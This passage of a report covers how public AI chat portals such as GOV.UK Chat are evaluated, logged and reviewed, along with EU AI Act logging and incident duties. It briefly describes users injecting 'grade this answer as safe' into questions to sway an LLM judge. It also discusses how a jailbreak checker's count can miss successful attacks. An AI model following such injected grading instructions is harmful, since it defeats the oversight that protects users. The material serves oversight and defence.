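On live questions, the judge usually has no model answer. It can check whether the chunks support the answer, but not whether the chunks are out of date. In the appeal-deadline case, a judge would have compared "three months" with the old text and passed it, as the output guardrail did. *govuk-chat-evaluation* can use Amazon's Nova models as judges, while Anthropic's Claude writes the service's answers. A judge from another supplier is less likely to repeat Claude's mistakes, but it would accept the same outdated chunk.

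For these reasons, people have to grade some of the same answers without first seeing the judge's verdict. The operator should then measure what share of the bad answers the judge catches and what share of its flags are correct, which in the invented month were 60% and 30%. Overall agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure because about 1% of the answers that month were bad, so a judge that passed everything would agree with them 99% of the time.

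The comparison holds only for the judge that the operator tested. A new model or a reworded prompt can make the judge stricter, and the number of flags may then double without any change in the portal. Each verdict should therefore include the judge's version, and the operator should keep a set of human-graded answers for testing each new version. Users can also attack a judge by writing "grade this answer as safe" in their question, so the set should include a few such attempts.

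### What did GOV.UK Chat's pilots measure?

GDS combined human and automated review in its two public pilots. The web pilot had 10,136 users and the four-week app pilot had 641. Users asked 26,508 questions across both pilots.

For the web pilot, staff scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand, with the pairs covering about 4.5% of the questions. For the app pilot, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, half of all the questions users asked, but GDS does not specify how much of this review was manual and how much was automated. GDS has used content designers and subject experts from several departments to assess answers, which suits a service that covers topics from visas to childcare.

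Accuracy rose from 76% in the team's earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance. GDS attributes the rise to both its data scientists' work and better models. It has not published how many answers each figure is based on or whether both tests used the same kinds of question, so it is hard to tell how much of the 14-point rise came from a better system and how much from a different test. If the 90% came from a random sample of 1,338 answers, the sampling error would be less than two percentage points either way.

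An average across all topics can also hide poor accuracy in one of them. If a fifth of questions concerned tax and the service got 70% of those right, along with 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy would still be 90%. Some evidence suggests a problem with tax. LITRG found lower accuracy in its own tax questions, though it notes that its sample was much smaller. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) cites a report in The Times in which the tax expert Dan Neidle described misleading answers about capital gains tax and the thresholds for tax-free childcare. Neither set of examples gives a reliable error rate, because the testers chose the questions. GDS could show whether the service is less accurate on tax by publishing its accuracy by topic.

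The average response took 10.7 seconds. Users accepted this wait, although their satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers. Running a slow judge before each answer would lengthen the wait, so it is better to run it afterwards, even though the user may read a bad answer before anybody flags it.

### What can the figure of 508 jailbreak attempts establish?

The guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts in the pilots, but the value of that result depends on how the team recognised an attempt. Before the first pilot, GDS promised that its team would actively monitor the system, but it has not explained how it counted the attempts.

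The government gave Parliament a similar assurance, also without explaining the method. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister, said in a written answer of 9 March 2026 that the system had "successfully prevented all attempted efforts to circumvent its safeguards" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Her answer covers only the October 2025 pilot.

The simplest method would be to count the questions that failed the jailbreak checker's test. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* does not connect the figure of 508 with the checker, and GDS may have counted another way.

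If GDS did count the fails, the figure leaves out any attack that fooled the checker, so it is unlikely to include a successful one. The figure could also be too high, because the checker may have failed some innocent questions. It would then be a fair measure of how often the guardrail acted, but not of its accuracy.

The figure would be much more informative if people had identified the attempts by reading the questions, regardless of what the checker decided. With no successes in 508 attempts, the true success rate for such attacks would then probably be below 0.6%, by the same rule of three applied to the red team's clean retests. Even then, the estimate would cover only the attacks people tried in the pilots, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

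Reviewers could also look for missed attacks in the 1,084 hand-scored answers from the web pilot. If these were a random sample and contained no successful jailbreaks, there could still have been up to about 65 among the pilot's 23,838 questions. GDS has not published how it chose the answers or whether the assessors looked for jailbreaks. The 1,338 app answers are less likely to help, because the team selected in-scope questions and an attack would usually be out of scope.

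GDS could use its own log to estimate how many attacks the checker missed, if it still has the records. Reviewers would look for attacks in a random sample of the questions that the checker passed. They would also search the rest with a different detector, because successful attacks are probably too rare to turn up often in a random sample. GDS could then publish the estimate alongside the number of attempts the checker caught.

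### Reconstruction after a complaint

The benefits claimant who appealed too late complains on 9 April. The investigator opens trace 7f3a and finds from the hash that the portal had given the model the old time limit of three months. Other people may have received the same answer, and any of them whose decision letter is dated after 9 March can still appeal within the new one-month limit.

The investigator therefore stops the error before looking for its cause. At the investigator's request, an engineer removes the old chunk from the index, and the portal answers questions about time limits with a link to the page. The investigator also suspends deletion of the affected traces.

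The reviewer then searches for other answers based on the old chunk. A search for its hash, 9c41e7, finds 310 live answers between 1 March, when the page changed, and 17 March. It finds none after that because release 42 went live on 17 March with new page-splitting software, which added a heading to every chunk and so changed every hash. The old text was still in the index under the hash b770e2, and a search for that hash finds another 420 answers.

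Some of these 730 answers were correct, because the person had asked only where to send the form. Software picks out the 520 that mention three months. A reviewer then reads a sample of the other 210, in case some state the limit in other words, such as "90 days" or "until early June".

The investigator then looks for the cause. Index state 2207 itself contains the old text, which rules out a cache of earlier search results. The likely cause is the engineer's change to the index-updating program on 27 February. To test this, a developer sends the same publishing message to the old and new versions of the program. The old version updates the chunk, but the new one misses changes inside tables, where the page gives its time limits.

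A fault like that would affect more than one page, so the developer compares every page in the index with the live website and finds 11 more that are out of date. Each needs its own search for affected users. According to GDS, GOV.UK Chat's index also relies on messages that the publishing system sends when someone publishes or updates a page. In a design like this, if a message is lost, the page could stay out of date until its next edit. A nightly comparison of the whole index with the website would catch the problem much sooner.

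The manager's waiver required a test of the new program by 15 March, but the audit trail contains no result. If the software had sent a reminder when the deadline passed, the team might have found the fault more than three weeks before the complaint.

The developers repair the program, rebuild the 12 pages and ask the question again through the app. They check that the new trace contains the current chunk as well as the right answer, because a model might occasionally produce "one month" for some other reason.

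### Telling the people affected

The 520 wrong answers went to 490 people. The portal can reach most of them by adding a correction to their conversations in the app, starting with those who may still have time to appeal. The lock-screen notification should show only that there is an update, since someone else might see it. The correction should include the date of the rule change, because the old limit may still apply to people with earlier decisions.

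GOV.UK Chat has some of what it would need to send people corrections in the app. According to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, the sign-in code that groups a person's questions also lets them continue a conversation over several sessions. Which? reports that the conversation history lasts 90 days and that GDS stores the data separately from people's sign-in identities. A correction could therefore reach people without revealing their names to the reviewer, but it would miss anyone whose history had expired, and people who have cleared their chats may also be hard to reach.

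For those people, the operator can put a notice on the appeals page and give the department's appeals staff the wording and dates of the wrong answer. Staff who receive a late appeal can then check whether the portal may have been responsible. They could also have raised the alarm earlier if they had noticed an unusual number of late appeals in early April. Percy and d'Avila Garcez recommend monitoring outcomes in this way, which can reveal errors that all the portal's internal checks missed.

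The person who complained should receive the exact answer, its date and any warnings displayed with it, because these details can affect the remedy. According to Which?, the tax authority considers whether its incorrect advice was clear and unconditional, whether the advice directly influenced what the taxpayer did and whether the taxpayer would be left worse off. LITRG advises users to take screenshots of answers, and an investigator can find the trace by searching for the wording in the screenshot. If no trace matches, either the screenshot or the log is wrong, and the investigator should not assume that it is the screenshot.

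Finally, the head of the portal team approves the repair, and the entry links to the complaint, the test of the two program versions and the list of affected pages. The manager who signed the waiver should not also approve the closure. The entry should give the reasons for the decision, including any awkward ones. *Output guardrails* is a good model because GOV.UK Chat's developers recorded that they had chosen the design partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. Later readers can see that this reason no longer applies and ask whether the design still makes sense.

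### When reviewers disagree or fall behind

Two careful reviewers can grade the same answer differently. The consumer group Which? asked GOV.UK Chat whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year, and it answered no. This is correct, because tax starts just above that amount, but Which? thought the answer could mislead someone who wanted to know when deductions begin. One reviewer might grade it as accurate and another as a harmful omission.

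The overall rate of agreement can make such differences look rare. Suppose two reviewers each grade the same 100 answers and each marks 10 as bad, but they have only 6 of these in common. They agree on 92 answers out of 100. However, 14 answers received a "bad" from at least one of them, and they agreed on fewer than half of those. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that allows for agreement by chance. It compares the observed agreement with what two people would reach if they gave out the same number of "bad" grades at random, here 82%:

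kappa = (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The British government's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) evaluation* includes agreement scores in an annex for its software, which analyses responses to public consultations. A portal's operator could publish similar scores with its accuracy figures.

Disagreement between reviewers matters most where bad answers are rare. If a second reviewer decided that one of the two unflagged bad answers in the invented month was acceptable, the estimate of missed errors would drop from 392 to 196. A second reviewer should therefore grade both answers and a random selection of those the first reviewer passed, because regrading only the bad ones could lower the estimate but never raise it. The log should keep both reviewers' grades and the final decision, and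 the reviewers should add difficult cases to their written guide.

A backlog causes a different problem, because the log then contains warnings that the operator received and ignored. In the invented month, reviewers read 200 of the 2,000 flagged answers, so about 540 bad answers probably remained among the other 1,800. If a user who received one of them later complained, the operator would find it harder to defend an ignored warning than an error no one could have noticed.

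Reading all 2,000 flags would take about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. Grouping them by chunk could shorten this greatly, since one outdated page may account for fifty flags. Reviewers should read the most serious groups first and watch the age of the oldest unread flag. Under the retention periods proposed earlier, the full text of an answer is deleted after 90 days, so a reviewer who reaches its flag later may be unable to establish what happened. The operator can also shorten the queue by flagging fewer answers, but it would then miss more bad ones.

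### Who should do the reviewing?

Developers understand their portal best, but they also have the most reason to think well of it. A developer who has spent a month on a fix may be inclined to grade a doubtful answer as acceptable. Developers should therefore explain how the system works, while someone outside the team chooses the sample and grades the answers. That person should report to a manager who won't suffer if the results are bad.

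Most of the published figures on GOV.UK Chat come from the organisation that runs it, although outside experts have helped with testing. LITRG and Which? have no such stake in the results, but they could test the service only by asking it questions. An outside reviewer with access to the log could also look up the chunks behind a wrong answer and count how many other people had received it.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. This is an unusually close form of outside review, though it covers Anthropic's own models and safety practices, not a portal. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal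 AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, the evaluators could freely give their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Readers know this because METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Under that right, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

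A portal's outside reviewer will face similar limits, since nobody should publish users' conversations or working attacks. The contract should therefore let the reviewer choose which traces to read and state publicly what the operator has withheld. If the operator chose the traces, it could leave out the 1,800 flagged answers that nobody had read, and the reviewer couldn't know.

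## What do laws and standards require?

An operator can negotiate how much of the log an outside reviewer sees, but the law requires it to keep some records. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the AI Act of 2024, which requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. Many portals that just explain published guidance are not high-risk under the Act.

GOV.UK Chat is a British service, so the Act is mainly a useful comparison. A British operator can still come under the Act if people in the EU use its system's output.

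### Which portals are high-risk?

The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Annex III lists the purposes that make a stand-alone system high-risk. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or runs it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. A council that commissions a portal and runs it under its own name is both.

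The council's heating-grant portal explains a published scheme to anyone who asks. Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't list that purpose, so the portal is very probably not high-risk. Giving a resident the wrong deadline doesn't change its class, because the class depends on what the portal is for. The Act still requires the portal to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

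Suppose a second portal asks residents about their income, rent and children, then tells the benefits office who qualifies. This portal is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits on behalf of a public authority. A portal that tells only the resident, "You probably don't qualify," and leaves the formal decision to staff is harder to classify. It also seems high-risk, because it evaluates one person's eligibility and a resident who believes the answer may never apply, though its operator could argue that it only explains the rules.

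A third portal answers a recruiter's questions about a folder of job applications, such as "Which of these candidates have managed a team?" Annex III lists systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so this portal is high-risk too. A portal that explains the employer's leave policy to the same recruiter is not high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts applications into a common format. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating their finances or performance at work, so it would rarely apply to the second or third portal. A provider that relies on the exemption has to document its reasoning before launch.

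A portal can also become high-risk later. If a council adapted its general portal to assess benefit claims, the council would take on the provider's duties, even if it had bought the software.

### What must a high-risk portal record?

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records relevant events automatically | Throughout the system's life |
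| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | A period that suits the purpose, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | The same |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, following a written plan | Throughout the system's life |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Usually within 15 days |

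For most systems, Article 12 sets purposes for the log but doesn't list the fields it must contain. The log must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. It must also support the provider's monitoring under Article 72 and the deployer's monitoring. The article doesn't mention prompts, retrieved chunks or guardrail verdicts, but a log containing only a recruitment portal's answers would serve these purposes badly.

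Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a supplier hosts the recruitment portal and the employer sees only a dashboard, the supplier probably has to keep most of the logs. The contract should specify who keeps each record, or each side may assume the other has it.

Under the three levels of access proposed earlier, the operator deletes full conversations after 90 days, which may be too soon given the six-month minimum. The Act doesn't specify whether "logs" include the text of conversations. If a high-risk portal records the text automatically, its operator should assume that they do and keep the text for at least six months. Both articles allow other laws, particularly data-protection law, to set a different period.

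The monitoring plan under Article 72 could include the monthly samples and error estimates described in the previous section. The European Commission must publish guidance on the plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

### When must a provider report an incident?

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. The incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

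- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. None of these is enough without one of the listed outcomes. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025, and another firm, Latham & Watkins, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026, so operators should treat the draft's examples as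 provisional.

In an invented example, an employer notices on 1 March 2028 that its recruitment portal leaves out qualified women who mention maternity leave. This probably breaches EU equality law, so it would count as a serious incident. The employer must tell the provider immediately. The provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the portal caused the breach, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did, and no later than 16 March, 15 days after the employer noticed. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

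Article 73 also bars the provider from investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes, until it has informed the authorities. In the appeal-deadline case, an engineer immediately removed the outdated chunk from the index. On a high-risk portal, the engineer should first save the release and index state, and the provider should notify the authority before anyone starts changing components to find the cause.

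Even a level 4 event may not be reportable. If, for a week, a general information portal told tenants to ignore court letters, Article 73 would not apply, because the portal isn't high-risk.

### When do the duties begin?

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as portals for benefits and hiring. For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

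Older systems get more time. If a company launches a recruitment portal before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only once its design changes significantly. A high-risk system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed significantly. Portals change often, so a provider may have to show whether a new model or use amounted to a significant change. A dated list of releases and approvals would be good evidence.

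The start date for incident reporting is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, and the amendments didn't change that date. But they postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, and they exempt systems already in service unless somebody significantly changes them from December 2027 onwards. This most likely means that portal providers have nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027. A provider building a recruitment portal now should still design its log to meet the reporting deadlines.

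### How do the two logging standards divide the work?

The Act sets broad duties and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The two relevant standards are ISO/IEC 24970, from the international bodies ISO and IEC, and prEN 18229-1, from their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the general technical method, while the European one relates it to the Act. This division follows a 1991 agreement under which ISO and CEN avoid duplicating work.

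The 2025 draft of the international standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, groups the triggers for a log entry into three kinds:

- **Operation:** software errors, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes.
- **Automated monitoring:** attacks, unwanted bias and gradual changes in the model's behaviour.
- **Human oversight:** actions by the people who supervise the system.

The organisation chooses which events to log based on risk, and must explain its criteria in the technical documentation. The documentation must also cover how the system handles failures, such as running out of log memory. An operator whose logging software silently discards its oldest records would have to disclose this.

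CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft of May 2026, repeats the purposes in Article 12 and explains what traceability means there. The logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. A release identifier would help verify the version, and the questions and answers would help verify how the system was used.

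The draft's definition of an event includes expected changes that do not occur. A guardrail check that never returns a verdict would therefore count as an event, which supports logging timeouts. If the harm from an identified hazard would be irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. For a portal that wrongly tells people they don't qualify for a benefit, this could mean keeping logs for far more than six months.

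The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", whereas earlier sections of this report treated a log's integrity and completeness as separate properties. An auditor who reports that a log "has integrity" should therefore say which sense they mean.

Neither the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, nor the European one, prEN 18229-1, appears to have been published yet. In June 2026, Smith described the international standard as a final draft and the European one as open for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists prEN 18229-1 as under development. A standards catalogue forecasts publication of prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027 and of the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027. The wording may change before then.

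Publication alone won't give prEN 18229-1 legal effect. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks that a standard accurately reflects the Act, then submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). EN 18286, on quality management, reached this stage on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. That standard doesn't create a presumption that a portal's logs satisfy Article 12.

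CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure for AI standards to make up for delays. Under the change described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard may skip the final vote if the earlier enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version, so a known weakness could remain in the first. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned of serious unintended consequences. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to ensure more openness in this work.

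### What is the legal status of red-team records?

The Act treats test records differently from live logs. A high-risk system's technical documentation must include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If the benefits portal in finding F-137 were high-risk, the reports on its retests could outlast the live traces by more than nine years. The Act doesn't specify whether every informal red-team attempt belongs in the documentation. A provider could reasonably include planned test runs, findings and retests, and log exploratory attempts separately.

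A successful attack in testing is not normally a serious incident because it harms nobody. But a reviewer who then searches the live traces for affected users, as one did for F-137, may find real harm. If the portal is high-risk and the harm is one of those listed, the provider has at most 15 days from discovering it to report it. The finding should therefore record when the red team first found the weakness and when the reviewer learned of each affected person.

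A provider may also have to share findings with another company. If a buyer turns a general system into a high-risk one, the amended Act requires the original provider to tell the buyer about known limitations and failure modes. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

The supplier of the underlying model may have its own duties. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing and to report serious incidents. The Commission does not treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A council that only uses the model in its portal doesn't take on these duties, but it can ask the supplier for relevant test results.

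Red-teamers have no general exemption from criminal law. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to an explanatory passage in the amending regulation, legitimate red-teaming to check compliance with the ban is acceptable only where national law provides a defence. A portal's testers should get legal advice before attempting such tests.

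### Which other rules and frameworks apply?

| Source | Status | Relevance to a portal's log |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law; most duties described here cover only high-risk systems | Logging, retention, monitoring and incident reports |
| EU and UK data-protection law | Binding on any portal that handles personal data | Limits on storage, security, users' rights and reports of data breaches |
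| UK algorithmic transparency records | Compulsory under government policy for central departments and some other public bodies; voluntary for councils | A public description of the system |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | A method for organising risk work |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Drafts, and voluntary even after publication | Technical detail on logging |

Data-protection law usually matters most for a general information portal, and it can apply even when no question contains a name. The operator must protect personal data, keep it only as long as its purpose requires, and be able to demonstrate compliance. If the processing is likely to put people at high risk, the operator must also assess that risk beforehand.

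The AI Act leaves data protection duties in place, so its six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't entitle an operator to keep conversations indefinitely. Users can ask for a copy of their data or for its erasure, although the operator can refuse to erase what the law requires it to keep. Reviewers' notes and findings that include a user's conversation also contain personal data.

The two laws can require reports about different events. If the council's portal gives a resident the wrong grant deadline, the council probably has nothing to report under either law. But if somebody steals the log of that conversation, the council must normally notify the data-protection regulator within 72 hours of learning of the theft, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

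Britain's algorithmic transparency records cover tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. GDS's record for GOV.UK Chat is one example.

The American standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups risk work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends plans for monitoring a system after launch, collecting users' feedback, and tracking and responding to incidents. An operator in any country can use it, and a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

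### Why do logs not prove compliance?

A provider can satisfy Article 12's logging requirement and still break the law. Suppose the recruitment portal's log is complete and unaltered, and shows that for eleven months the portal left out women who mentioned maternity leave. The log might fully meet the requirement, but it would also be strong evidence that the provider had failed to manage risks and that the employer had failed to monitor the portal.

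The Act has separate requirements for risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. Before launch, the provider must check the system against them in a conformity assessment. A log can supply evidence for several of these requirements, but somebody has to compare that evidence with each one, so a backlog of unread flags doesn't amount to monitoring.

Authorities can ask for the logs, and for most portals the request would come from a national authority. The Commission's AI Office is responsible instead where the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system, with some exceptions. It also covers AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and order an operator to retain data. It can also fine an operator for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An operator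 that knows its log has a gap should disclose it when handing over the records.

### Was it right to postpone the EU duties?

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly by pointing to the late arrival of standards, guidance and national authorities. Without these, they argued, companies would face higher costs and countries might apply the rules differently. Smaller providers would probably suffer most, because they have fewer lawyers to interpret broad provisions such as Article 12. The final text also gives companies more certainty than the original proposal. As the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) explains, it sets fixed dates, whereas the Commission had proposed tying the start to the readiness of supporting measures.

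The delay also disadvantages people who apply for jobs or benefits. Between August 2026 and December 2027, the operator of a high-risk portal has no duty under the Act to keep the logs that would explain the portal's serious mistakes, so a rejected applicant may have little evidence for a complaint. The exemption for older systems makes this worse, because any private portal that launches during the delay can stay outside the high-risk rules until somebody significantly changes it.

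The argument about standards is only partly convincing for logging. Providers can keep their existing logs for six months without a European standard. prEN 18229-1 could help with the harder task of deciding which events a hiring portal should record. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to reach the Official Journal. If prEN 18229-1 comes out on 30 May 2027 and takes equally long, providers will have only about three months before the duties begin on the new date.

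The EU could have introduced the simplest duties in August 2026, including the six-month minimum for keeping logs, and postponed those that depend on technical standards. This would have preserved some evidence for applicants without making providers guess what a future standard would require. However, part of the definition of a high-risk system would also have had to apply earlier, and providers would have had to classify their portals without finished guidance.
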